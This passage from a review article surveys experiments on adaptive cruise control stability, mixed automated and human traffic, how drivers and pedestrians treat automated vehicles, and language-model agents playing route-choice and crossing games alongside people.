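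The model fitted to the two-car tests had predicted that the last car would slow only to about 33 mph. Two-car tests may therefore understate how unstable a long line of cars is.

A string-unstable system can still damp some disturbances. Gunter, Janssen and colleagues (2019), in *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data*, tested a 2015 luxury electric car and found it string unstable at both its shortest and longest following-distance settings. When they simulated lines of these cars, some disturbances shrank. This fits the theory, in which a car can amplify slow disturbances and damp quick ones.

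The gap setting can determine whether cars using adaptive cruise control damp or amplify a disturbance. In *Requiem on the positive effects of commercial adaptive cruise control*, Ciuffo, Mattas and colleagues (2021) lined up ten production cars from seven brands at a Hungarian proving ground. On a nearly flat circular platform, a lead car travelling at 30 or 40 km/h braked hard and then sped up again. At the shortest gap setting, the disturbance more than doubled between the second car and the last. At the medium setting it stayed about the same, and at the longest it shrank by almost half.

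The next day they used a course with hills and bends, where the lead car tried to hold a constant speed. Disturbances now grew at every setting, though they grew least at the longest. The problem was worst where a downhill stretch turned uphill. In one run at the shortest setting, the first car slowed to 26 km/h there and the last to almost 10 km/h. On a flat road, disturbances reach a car mainly from the car ahead, but a hill also disturbs each car directly, an effect most theoretical analyses leave out.

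A road can normally carry fewer cars when the gaps between them are longer, but instability cancels some of the advantage of short gaps. At the shortest setting, the line initially carried about 2,000 vehicles per hour, similar to human drivers. After the lead car slowed from 40 to 20 km/h, the flow was 407 vehicles per hour lower while the cars sped up again than while they slowed down. The loss was 106 at the medium setting and 4 at the longest. The medium setting therefore carried the most traffic after large disturbances. On the hilly course, setting one or two cars in the middle of the line to the longest gap also reduced the loss considerably.

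Amplification also wastes energy. On the flat platform, the last car in the short-gap lines used 35–71% more energy at the wheels than the lead car. There were no crashes, but drivers or automatic emergency braking intervened several times. Ciuffo and colleagues note that these interventions may partly reflect caution, so they are weak evidence of how many crashes would otherwise have occurred.

Ciuffo and colleagues describe similar problems on public roads, where a line of seven cars with Level 2 systems became unstable when all of them used ACC during a trip of almost 500 km. But instability may not be inevitable, since a Toyota RAV4 in the Hungarian tests seemed to damp disturbances at every setting, although its position in the line could explain this. The cars in these tests were from model years 2015 to 2019, so the results may not describe the systems on sale in 2026.

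### Mixed lines of people and machines

Real traffic will mix several automated cars with human-driven ones for a long time before every car is automated. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Oscillation growth in mixed traffic flow*, spread six automated cars evenly through lines of 7, 10, 13 and 20 vehicles on a straight test track. The automated cars kept a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The lead car held a steady 20 or 30 km/h, so the oscillations had to come from the cars behind it. In comparison runs of the three longer lines, people drove all the following cars.

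The table shows how much the average speed of the line fluctuated, as a standard deviation in km/h, first with human drivers only and then with the six automated cars.

| Cars in the line | Automated share of followers | Fluctuation at 20 km/h | Fluctuation at 30 km/h | Increase in the line's length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 67% | 1.62 → 0.42 | 1.80 → 0.56 | 27–30% |
| 13 | 50% | 1.09 → 1.04 | 1.49 → 1.12 | 25–30% |
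| 20 | 32% | 1.12 → 1.10 | 2.31 → 1.12 | 15–20% |

The automated cars made the 10-car line much smoother. Zheng and colleagues found no significant effect on how oscillations grew from car to car in the 13-car and 20-car lines. The large drop in the 20-car line at 30 km/h looks like an exception, but it is based on only two runs with human drivers.

The smoothing came with a large drop in traffic flow. At a given speed, a line that is 30% longer carries about 23% fewer vehicles per hour. In the 13-car line, flow fell by at least a fifth, with little smoothing.

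Six automated cars among 13 human drivers achieved little, although one car on the ring had calmed 20. The difference is probably mostly due to what the software was designed to do. The car on the ring let its gap stretch and shrink to hold a steady speed, while the six cars followed a fixed time gap, much as production ACC does. Even without delay, their settings give a value of about 1.6 on the stability condition, below the required 2. They were therefore slightly string unstable, and oscillations grew slightly in the 7-car line, where all the followers were automated. They amplified oscillations less than the human drivers did, but in theory no share of such cars can stop a disturbance from growing.

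Better settings might avoid much of the trade-off. In a simulation of the 20-car line, making the automated cars react more strongly to speed differences slowed the growth of oscillations and shortened the line by about 5 metres. When they reacted less strongly, the 15th car hit the 14th as the line was starting up.

*Multi-Source Human-in-the-Loop Digital Twin Testbed for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to study crashes that would be too dangerous to test with full-size cars. The testbed combines 1:14-scale cars on a table with virtual cars. Several people can drive at once from simulators, and either kind of car can have a human or an automated driver. In tests of mixed platoons, automated cars using cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) reduced disturbances, but collisions still occurred in safety-critical scenarios. The tests are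 a poor guide to how often such collisions would happen on a road, because drivers in a simulator can't be hurt in a crash.

### The test on Interstate 24

In November 2022, researchers put 100 automated cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. They expected these cars to make up 1–3% of the traffic, or one for every 30 to 100 human-driven vehicles. Along part of the road, 276 cameras tracked the vehicles.

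Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, analyse one of the 100 cars as it met one wave. It was a Toyota RAV4 that used the standard sensors of its factory ACC but ran the team's own software. The software calculated three accelerations and applied the lowest:

- the highest acceleration that would still let the car stop safely if the vehicle ahead braked as hard as possible
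- the acceleration needed to reach a steady target speed
- an acceleration that anticipated what the vehicle ahead would do, so that the car could respond early and gently

A central computer could supply the target speed using information about traffic further ahead. Without that information, the car estimated the target speed mainly from the average speed of the vehicle in front.

The variance of speed was 19.6 m²/s² among the vehicles up to 1,400 metres ahead of the car and 9.4 among those up to 400 metres behind, a reduction of 52%. The standard deviation fell by about 31% on the motorway, and this is the figure to compare with the 81% reduction on the ring, which was also in the standard deviation.

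The effect also faded with distance. Compared with traffic ahead of the car, the variance was about 50% lower over the first 600 metres behind it, 22% lower over the first 1,000 metres, and 5% higher over the first 1,400 metres. If each vehicle in slow traffic takes up about 20 metres of its lane, 600 metres holds 30 vehicles. Keeping a whole lane smooth would then take roughly one such car in every 30 vehicles, or about 3% of traffic, evenly spaced.

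The evidence is weaker than on the ring because the team couldn't make this wave disappear and return by switching the controller on and off. Waves also change as they travel, so some of the difference between the vehicles ahead and behind could have other causes. The comparison with another lane helps, though, because that lane had no automated car and the wave continued through it.

The motorway also caused problems that don't arise on a ring. A close cut-in or very hard braking by the vehicle ahead could switch the controller off, and it couldn't switch on again below 20 mph. In slow traffic, the driver then had to follow the software's commands by hand, while a researcher in the passenger seat watched the computer. The front sensor also lost the vehicle ahead several times, which can happen on hills and bends. The team had to prevent this from causing a loop in which the car drove too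 slowly, fell too far back for its radar to find the vehicle ahead, and so kept driving too slowly.

### Do human drivers damp waves or create them?

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* that human inconsistency keeps traffic smooth, and that the uniform behaviour of ACC, at least as manufacturers sell it, makes traffic fragile. This is almost the reverse of what the ring experiments suggest, which is that people create waves and a well-designed machine can remove them.

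In an experiment in Hefei, China, 25 human-driven cars travelled in a line at about 39 km/h. Small changes in speed stayed scattered and no wave formed. In a comparable line of cars with adaptive cruise control (ACC), six bands of slow traffic formed and grew stronger.

Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because people sometimes leave extra room, which absorbs small disturbances: a driver who is well back can let the gap shrink a little instead of braking. ACC keeps roughly the same time gap at every speed, but people's gaps vary much more. In repeated tests with 11 drivers, most time gaps clustered around a typical value, with a long tail of larger, more cautious ones. The largest gaps grew much faster with speed above about 24 km/h.

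This mechanism is plausible, but the comparison of the two lines is weak evidence for it. The human line was real, but the ACC line was simulated using values from Gunter and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues also selected the human run from several, so it shows that a human line can stay smooth, but not that human lines usually do.

The simulated ACC line also behaved unlike real cars. Even in the calmest scenario, the root-mean-square acceleration was 6.2 m/s², about twice the 3 m/s² limit on the simulated controller's acceleration commands. To match this, real cars would have to brake close to their limits for much of the trip. The simulation's estimate that ACC increases fuel use by a factor of 2.7 to 5 is therefore hard to trust as a guide to real traffic. Zhou and colleagues describe the fuel figures as specific to their scenarios, not as predictions for ACC in general.

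In other experiments with human drivers, waves formed on the rings, and oscillations grew along the all-human lines of cars studied by Zheng and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2026 paper. Gunter and colleagues' 2019 study of the electric car cites an experiment in which jams emerged in a line of 51 human-driven cars.

Speed may explain part of the disagreement, since the ring tests took place near or below the turning point. But oscillations also grew in the all-human lines at 30 km/h, which is above that point for most drivers.

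The instructions given to drivers may matter more. On the ring, researchers told drivers to close any gap that opened, and Zheng and colleagues told theirs to follow closely whenever it was safe. Both instructions discourage the large gaps that are supposed to absorb disturbances. If people normally leave more room, these experiments exaggerate how unstable human traffic is.

Human drivers may also be close to the boundary between damping and amplifying disturbances, as Lyu and colleagues' fitted model suggested. Over a line of 24 followers, a disturbance would roughly double if each driver enlarged it by 3%, and roughly halve if each reduced it by 3%. Small differences between drivers or runs could then produce opposite results, so a single run would be weak evidence about drivers in general.

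There is better support for the weaker claim that people amplify disturbances less than production ACC does at short gap settings. Ciuffo and colleagues cite tests on public motorways in which the same cars used more energy under ACC than with people driving. But energy use measures waves only indirectly, and Gunter and colleagues warn that their tests don't show whether ACC is better or worse than people.

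Even if people do better than today's ACC, their variability may not be the reason. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the lead car drove steadily, so variation among the followers probably started the oscillations. In the model that best reproduced their results, each driver's preferred time gap drifts randomly between 0.3 and 1.55 seconds. Variability may help break up waves, but it also creates the small disturbances that grow into them.

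Following a fixed rule doesn't necessarily make traffic unstable either. The controllers on the ring followed fixed rules and removed waves, and production ACC at its longest gap setting damped disturbances on flat ground. The ten cars in Hungary came from seven brands, but this variety didn't prevent amplification at the shortest setting. If people have an advantage, it seems more likely to come from the room they leave at higher speeds, and engineers could program a car to leave the same room without making it inconsistent. Researchers could test this by having the same people drive in a line twice, once told to close every gap and once driving normally.

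## Experiments on how people behave around automated vehicles

A driver behind an automated car may be responding to how the car moves or to the knowledge that software is driving it. These two causes are easy to confuse because many automated cars both look and drive differently from other cars. If people respond only to the movement, their behaviour should change when new software makes the car move differently, whereas if they respond to what they believe about the car, a news report could change their behaviour even though the car drives exactly as before.

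### Following an automated car

*Impact of Autonomous Vehicles on the Car-Following Behaviour of Human Drivers* (Zhang, Masoud and Masoud) describes a 2019 field experiment by Rahmati and colleagues with a line of three cars. A person always drove the last car, while the middle one was either human-driven or automated. People followed the automated car more closely. *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports that the experiment had nine drivers, who also drove more smoothly behind the automated car. If the automated car drove more smoothly than a person, that alone may explain why people followed it more closely.

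Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, tested whether drivers respond to how an automated car drives or to knowing that it is automated. Ten drivers each made 14 runs behind a lead car at speeds of up to 60 km/h. In some runs they could see that the car was automated, and in others it looked like any other car. They followed it no differently from a human-driven car when they couldn't tell it was automated. When they could, some drivers came closer, some stayed further back and some didn't change. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the response depends on how far a driver trusts the technology, not on how the car drives.

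The division into believers, sceptics and indifferent drivers is only suggestive, because it is based on ten drivers and a clustering algorithm will find groups in almost any data. It does show how an average can hide an effect. In the test by Soni and colleagues, half the drivers left a longer gap behind a car marked as self-driving and half left a shorter one, so there was no significant difference overall. Believers and sceptics may have cancelled each other out, but random variation would produce much the same result.

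Movement clearly matters too. In the virtual-reality intersection study by Broaddus and colleagues, drivers accelerated differently depending on how the automated car behaved.

Drivers may also copy automated vehicles that they aren't following. Gouy, Wiedemann and colleagues (2014), in *Driving next to automated vehicle platoons*, asked 30 people to follow a car on a simulated motorway while platoons drove alongside with time gaps of either 0.3 or 1.4 seconds between vehicles. People kept shorter average and minimum gaps beside the tightly spaced platoons, and spent more time less than a second behind the car ahead. Copying short gaps is dangerous because a human driver can't react as fast as a platoon linked by radio. In the car-following model, shorter gaps also make a line of cars less stable.

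The effect disappeared when the spacing of the platoons changed, which suggests that people were adjusting to what they could see and had not formed a habit. Soni and colleagues list two later Dutch simulator studies with similar results. In one, with 51 drivers, people accepted gaps up to 12.7% shorter at on-ramps when the platoons had their own lane.

How automated cars affect the drivers who follow them is still not well understood, according to *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2026).

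### Pulling out in front of one

Soni and colleagues found a clearer effect when the apparently automated car was behind the participant. They tested 18 men, most of whom worked in science or engineering, on a quiet Dutch road. The same professional drove the same Toyota Prius in every run, but in some runs the car carried a fake lidar and a "Self-driving" sticker, and the driver held the wheel low down. Participants waited beside the road while the Prius approached at 40 km/h, and lowered a hand to mark the last moment at which they would still have pulled out. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car appeared to be driving itself.

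Before the last three runs with the "self-driving" car, each participant read a short note about it. One version said the car drove very safely and predicted other road users accurately, and the other said it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. Among the nine people who read the positive note, the average gap fell by 1.2 seconds, from 8.8 to 7.6, which is about 14 metres at that speed. When they overtook the car, they returned to its lane 1.3 seconds ahead of it, compared with 1.7 seconds in the runs before participants had read either note. The negative note had no significant effect, perhaps because people could still see a driver in the car.

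The label made no significant difference to how closely participants followed the car or how much room they left beside it while overtaking. Soni and colleagues suggest this is because drivers control those distances themselves. When someone pulls out or moves back in ahead of a car, that car's driver or software has to help avoid a collision, and participants apparently expected software to do this well.

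The hand signal is weaker evidence than the overtaking, because lowering a hand a little later carries no risk. The experimenters had also shown everyone how to recognise the "self-driving" car, so the test provides little evidence about drivers who don't notice or don't care. But a German simulator study with 17 participants, which Soni and colleagues also review, found a similar effect. Under time pressure, people were more likely to accept a gap at an intersection if the approaching car was automated.

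### Recordings from real roads

On real roads, nobody tells drivers what to look for. Zhang, Masoud and Masoud analyzed more than 1,000 hours of recordings from automated cars that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran on a fixed urban route. People followed these cars at shorter and less variable time gaps than they followed human-driven cars, which matches the three-car experiment.

Their way of deciding when a driver had realised that the car ahead was automated is questionable, though. If the driver's time gap changed in a way that the lead car's movement could not explain, they took the change as the moment of recognition and analysed only the driving after it. If there was no such change, they assumed that the driver had known all along. They therefore inferred awareness from the behaviour that awareness is supposed to explain, and a driver who came closer for some other reason would be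 counted as having just recognised the car.

The evidence on lane changes comes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of short recordings made by Waymo's cars. In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) compared 706 cases in which a human driver cut in front of a Waymo car with 3,172 in which a human driver cut in front of another human-driven car. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.6 metres in front of the human-driven cars. The difference remained when they compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40–65 km/h.

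Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers either exploit the Waymo's caution or have learned that it brakes reliably. But the drivers who cut in front of a Waymo were typically about 7 km/h faster than it, compared with 4 km/h when they cut in front of a human driver. The extra 3 km/h would make up the missing two metres in a little over two seconds. Cut-ins that left less than 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo, at 9% compared with 14%. A Waymo also tends to leave a larger space ahead of it, which changes who cuts in and how.

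The measurements also have problems. The median "minimum distance" during the manoeuvre is 12.1 metres for the Waymo cases, which is longer than the median gap at the moment of entry. This is impossible under the paper's definitions, in which both are distances between bumpers and the minimum covers the whole manoeuvre. The two-metre difference may be real, but better measurements are needed to confirm it.

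Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, used 7,636 lane changes from the same dataset and sorted the drivers into "cooperative" and "defective" groups. A cooperative lane change was slower and smoother. A cooperative driver in the target lane slowed down for the car moving in. Their counts allow a comparison of how people treated the two kinds of car:

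| What the human driver was doing | Cooperative towards a Waymo | Cooperative towards another person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moving in ahead of the other car | 61.4% | 56.9% |
| Letting the other car move in ahead | 32.5% | 25.5% |

People were therefore slightly gentler with Waymos than with each other, which doesn't look like widespread exploitation. This is consistent with the shorter gaps, since a driver can move in smoothly and still be close. The second row is harder to interpret, because the method counts braking as cooperation even when the Waymo moved in too close and forced the driver to brake.

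Chung and colleagues also estimated what each driver stood to gain or lose. The game of chicken, the usual model of people taking advantage of cautious cars, fit fewer than 1% of the lane changes from either driver's point of view. The estimate relies on a model that predicts individual outcomes only moderately well. Because of inaccuracies in the data, Chung and colleagues present their work as a demonstration of a method.

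Zhang, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined those inaccuracies in *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* by comparing the dataset with helicopter footage of driverless taxis in Phoenix in 2023. They found that the dataset contains too few short gaps and too little abrupt braking, perhaps partly because Waymo's processing smooths each vehicle's path. The dataset's driving also dates from before 2021, so neither lane-change study shows how people treat the more assertive Waymos of 2025.

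### Pedestrians and the empty driver's seat

The most visible difference for pedestrians is that an automated vehicle may have no driver to look at. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues tested how people respond to this in *Ghost driver* (2016) by hiding a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat. At a pedestrian crossing and a traffic circle, 67 people encountered the seemingly empty car. Those on foot reported seeing no driver but generally managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crossing just as they were about to step out. This fits the observations from Leeds, Munich and Athens, where pedestrians relied mainly on a vehicle's movement.

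Carmakers have proposed lights and displays to replace the driver's glance. *Evaluation of Vehicle-to-Pedestrian Communication Displays for Autonomous Vehicles* (Clamann, Aubert and Cummings, 2017) tested displays on the front of a van that appeared to drive itself. Pedestrians mostly decided when to cross from familiar cues such as the van's distance, even though many of them said that automated vehicles needed extra displays, so asking people what they want is a poor way to predict what they will use.

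A display that people use can mislead them. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020), Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues had 60 people cross a road repeatedly in a virtual-reality simulator. A signal on the car normally lit up when the car was going to yield. It increased trust, and people crossed earlier when it came on before the car began to slow. Then, without warning, the signal came on and the car kept going. About a third stepped into the road. They had learned to rely on the light and were paying less attention to the car's speed. A signal that is nearly always right may be more dangerous when it fails than one people have not learned to trust.

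Some studies of cyclists record only what people say they would do. In one cited by Soni and colleagues, cyclists watched video animations and chose to yield to automated cars more often after reading negative information about the cars. In Soni and colleagues' own road test, negative information had no significant effect on drivers. Cyclists and drivers aren't directly comparable, but it would be risky to assume that a choice made while watching a video predicts behaviour on the road.

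### Do people exploit cautious machines?

The smaller gaps could mean that people are taking advantage of automated cars, or only that they expect a machine to react quickly. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) studied the first possibility outside traffic. In nine experiments, people played economic games for money with either a person or an AI system. They expected the AI to be as cooperative as a human partner but cooperated less with it themselves, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. They seem to have felt less obliged to return a machine's cooperation.

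The road test by Soni and colleagues showed a similar pattern. Participants accepted smaller gaps in front of the "self-driving" car than in front of the ordinary one, although they reported no more trust in it. In the runs with the "self-driving" car, however, participants who trusted it more accepted smaller gaps. This result is at least as consistent with confidence in the car's abilities as with a lack of consideration for it.

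A robotaxi also differs from a machine in an economic game because it may carry passengers, and anyone who forces it to stop delays them. If people are less considerate to machines because they think no human loses anything, they might behave better towards a robotaxi with a visible passenger. An experimenter could test this while keeping the car's driving the same.

The right remedy depends on the motive. Fines or more assertive driving might deter someone who knows that the car will always give way, but they would do little about a driver who believes that 7 metres is plenty of room for an automated car. That driver needs an accurate idea of how quickly the car can brake. The positive note in the Dutch test was meant to reassure people, and it made them leave less room.

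So far, the experimental evidence for exploitation is stronger than the evidence from real roads. The economic games measured exploitation directly, though participants faced no physical danger. The road recordings involve real danger, but they don't show people's motives, and their results are inconsistent.

### How driver assistance affects turn-taking

Automation can also change how people treat each other. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, recruited 300 people online and put them in pairs. Each person steered a small robot car over the internet, using the view from its camera. The two cars drove towards each other on a single-lane road, so at least one had to swerve onto the verge, where its speed dropped by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds. Players could earn up to $1.50 per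 round, and earned less the longer their car took to arrive.

If driving straight through is worth b and a player loses c by swerving, a player who swerves gets b − c and the other gets b. If both drive straight, they crash and get nothing. Players who take turns swerving average b − c/2 each, which is more than the b − c each gets if both always swerve. But one player has to swerve first without knowing whether the other will swerve next time.

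Some pairs had automatic braking, which stopped the car once when it came close to an obstacle. Others had automatic steering, which swerved at the last moment. Some had both systems or neither. In half the pairs in the main experiment, players could also send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" There were 15 pairs in each combination, and this table gives the share of rounds in which they took turns:

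| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Without messages, automatic braking raised the share of rounds in which exactly one player gave way from 34.6% to 48.6%, because it gave people more time to settle who would go first. Automatic steering cut the share to 4.7%, because people no longer needed to settle that.

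Automatic steering also changes the incentives. When both players keep going, they no longer crash but get b − c*, where c* is the time lost in the automatic swerve. If c* is no larger than c, driving straight is at least as good as swerving, whatever the other player does. Without messages, players responded by leaving the swerve to the machine 88% of the time. They also used the messaging function less often, 15% of the time compared with 42% without assistance.

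Incentives don't explain everything. A car with both systems stopped, then crawled, and only then swerved. The automatic swerve therefore left players worse off than giving way, and taking turns again had the best payoff. Yet pairs with both systems took turns in only 5.3% of rounds even when they could send messages, compared with 24.7% for pairs without assistance. Shirado and colleagues suggest that the technology made people stop seeing the encounter as a shared problem.

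In this game, automatic steering reduced crashes, which happened in 10.7% of rounds when players had neither assistance nor messages. Players with automatic steering also arrived 2.5 seconds sooner on average and earned 12.5 cents more per round. But these benefits depend on having a verge to swerve onto. On a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, drivers would still have to agree on who goes first, which might be harder for people who had stopped practising.

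To test whether the effect lasts, Shirado and colleagues switched the steering system on or off after the fifth round for another 30 pairs. People quickly stopped giving way once it was switched on, but they did not give way significantly more often after it was switched off. The norm of giving way may take time to recover, but this result comes from only five rounds with 15 pairs, which may be too few to detect a real increase.

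A follow-up study, *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), compared physical robot cars with virtual ones, using 120 pairs of people. People had fewer conflicts and took turns more when the cars were physical, but automatic steering again weakened turn-taking, and its effect outweighed the benefit of physical cars. Messages helped mainly when the cars were physical and had no assistance. Driving simulators may therefore underestimate how well people can coordinate on a real road.

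A person partly controlled every car in these experiments, so the results are evidence about driver assistance and don't show how people would take turns with a robotaxi.

### Learning over months and years

Most of these experiments lasted no longer than a day for each participant. Drivers in the Dutch test met the "self-driving" car six times, and pairs in the robot-car game played ten rounds. Someone who lives in a city with robotaxis may meet several of them every day for years.

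People seem to start adapting quickly. Dutch drivers who followed the "self-driving" car before accelerating past it left smaller gaps when moving back in over successive encounters. Those who overtook in one continuous movement showed no such trend. The test was too short to show whether the gaps would have kept shrinking, levelled off or grown again after a near miss.

Chung and colleagues simulated repeated lane changes and found that cooperation increased whether automated vehicles made up 20%, 50% or 80% of traffic. But the simulated drivers learned by copying neighbours who did better, and the payoffs came from old recordings. Those payoffs would change if people discovered a new way to exploit the cars.

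Over time, people may also learn about a robotaxi fleet differently from how they learn about other drivers. In the robot-car game, people could return a favour because they met the same partner again. On a busy road they rarely meet the same driver twice, but all the cars in a fleet may run the same software. People can then apply what they learn from one car to thousands of others, and come to know the fleet much as they would a regular partner. But if the software keeps no record of who gave way, the fleet can't reward or punish people for what they did before, so they have less reason to cooperate with it.

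## Experiments with language-model agents and people, and what carries over from traffic

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out. Like the cars in a robotaxi fleet, thousands of these agents may run on the same model while working for different people. Two experiments from 2026 tested language models in simple traffic games that people also played, which makes the results easier to compare with those from real vehicles.

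### Fifty copies and two roads

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave agents a daily choice between two identical roads. If n of N commuters take a road, the trip along it lasts

20 + 80·n/N minutes

An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip. If a share p takes one of the roads, the average over all commuters is

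60 + 160·(p − ½)²

so the group loses time whenever it leans towards either road.

Fifty agents played for 60 rounds. Each was a separate copy of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with its reasoning mode switched off. An agent saw the rules, its own road and travel time for the previous five days, and that morning's traffic broadcast. It could not communicate with the others. Ezaki and colleagues tried four broadcasts, with ten runs of each:

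| Broadcast | Agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Agents changing roads each day | Average travel time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96% | 99% | 96 min |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 69% | 66% | 71 min |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 54% | 71% | 64 min |
| The tip plus a warning | 4% | 7% | 95 min |

The one-sentence warning said that many drivers were likely to see the same tip and switch, so the emptier road might become congested. Nearly all the agents then stayed where they were, even though their own records showed one slow day after another, and the emptier road stayed nearly empty. With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the crowded trip takes 95 minutes, and any one of the 47 could have cut it to 26 by switching alone. In all ten runs, nearly all the agents settled on one road, and this had not changed when the researchers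 extended the runs to 100 rounds.

Trips were just as slow without a broadcast, but for the opposite reason. Almost every agent left the previous day's slow road each morning, so the jam moved with them. Fifty agents choosing roads by coin toss would have averaged 60.8 minutes, which is faster than under any of the four broadcasts.

Warning only some of the agents helped. When 12 of the 50 received the tip and warning and the rest saw yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 63.5 minutes, compared with 71 when everyone saw the travel times. About 70% of agents who see the times choose the emptier road, but only 4% of warned agents do, so warning roughly 30% of the agents brings the share of all agents on that road close to half.

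The jam depended more on the warning than on habit. In five runs, the researchers replaced the warning with travel times after round 30. The next morning, at least 96% of the agents chose the empty road and jammed it instead, but average travel times later fell to around 70 minutes.

### Which models locked onto one road

Ezaki and colleagues repeated the test with other models and settings. Average times in minutes, over five runs each, were:

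| Model | Tip only | Tip plus warning | Runs locked onto one road with the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 | 0 of 5 |
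| GPT-6 Luna, default reasoning | 92.4 | 89.5 | 5 of 5 |

The last column overstates how well Claude and Gemini did. A run counted as locked only if no more than 20% of agents changed roads each day, and three of the five Claude runs exceeded that limit by less than one percentage point. Both models were already slow with the tip alone, so there was less room for the warning to make them worse.

Reasoning does not reliably fix the problem either. It helped GPT-5.4 mini, but the newer GPT-6 Luna locked onto one road in every run at its default reasoning setting, even without the warning.

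The wording of the prompts probably matters a lot. Every prompt asked the agents to consider how other drivers might react, which encourages second-guessing. All three runs with one rewording of the warning still locked, while none did with another, which averaged 83 minutes. Adding yesterday's travel times to the original warning lowered the average only to 86 minutes. The exact figure of 95 minutes is therefore specific to one model, one setting and a few phrasings. But the shift away from the recommended road appeared in every model and setting except GPT-6 Luna with reasoning, which was already avoiding that road.

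### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 240 people online to play in 12 groups of 20, with a bonus for shorter trips. Groups that saw the previous day's travel times averaged 62.0 minutes, and groups that saw the tip and warning averaged 61.8, about the same as if players had chosen routes by coin toss. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

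People second-guessed each other too. Of the 119 who answered a questionnaire after playing the game with the warning, 47 said they usually took the other road because they expected people to switch, and 38 said they took the road that looked faster. But throughout the game, some people nearly always followed the tip and others nearly always avoided it, so on average 51% followed it. By contrast, 98 of 100 agents in groups of the same size followed it on fewer than one day in ten.

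This variety is a plausible reason the people succeeded, though the experiment didn't test its effect separately. The comparison is also imperfect, because the people had money at stake and their instructions didn't ask them to anticipate others' reactions.

Another 240 people played in 24 mixed groups, with GPT-5.4 mini agents in 5, 10 or 15 of the 20 seats. Everyone saw the tip and the warning. The top and bottom rows of this table come from the separate all-human and all-agent groups:

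| Agents among 20 players | People taking the recommended road | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Group average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 51% | 61.8 min | – | 61.8 min |
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min |
| 10 | 83% | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min |
| 20 | – | – | 96 min | 96 min |

If 15 agents take one road and 5 people take the other, the formula gives trips of 80 minutes for the agents and 40 for the people. People had therefore gained nearly all of the advantage available to them. The researchers told them that some players were AI-controlled but not how many, and their guesses of the AI share averaged 63%, 67% and 69% when the true shares were 25%, 50% and 75%. Even so, they could learn which road to take from their own travel times.

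In the crossing game, a pedestrian who exploits a cautious car makes it wait. On the two roads, people also took advantage of predictable machines, but everybody gained, although very unequally. A person who took the empty road also shortened the trip for the agents left behind.

Delay in this game barely changed until half the players were agents, then rose steeply, and was greatest when all of them were. That is closer to the Gothenburg simulation, where conflicts kept rising with automation, than to the peak near 50% that Miller expects on real roads. The game measures lost time, not danger, so its results can't settle that disagreement. They do suggest that a mixture might do better than machines alone because people can compensate for identical agents, as long as there are enough people.

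The evidence that the agents' share has an effect is fairly strong. All eight groups with 15 agents were more lopsided than any of the 16 groups with fewer agents. The one weakness is that the planned test, which gave p = 0.004, treated eight sets of groups as independent, although some took part on the same evenings.

### One model and one person at a crossing

Agreeing with a single person on who goes first is a different problem for a model. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, began by recording how people do it. Ninety-six adults played 3,456 games in which one player controlled the speed of a pedestrian and another the speed of a vehicle on a crossing path. Each player started with 50 points and lost about 17 for every second spent speeding up or slowing down. Whoever crossed first gained 50. After a collision,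 the vehicle's player scored −100 and the pedestrian's −150. A pair therefore did best if they settled the order early and changed speed as little as possible.

A game lasted about six seconds, too short for a language model to keep up. Yang and colleagues instead took 6,924 moments from the recordings and had a language model choose one player's speed for the next two seconds. The other player's recorded movement continued unchanged, so that person couldn't react to the model. A neural network trained on the human games estimated the chances of a collision and of crossing first, so the collision figures are predictions.

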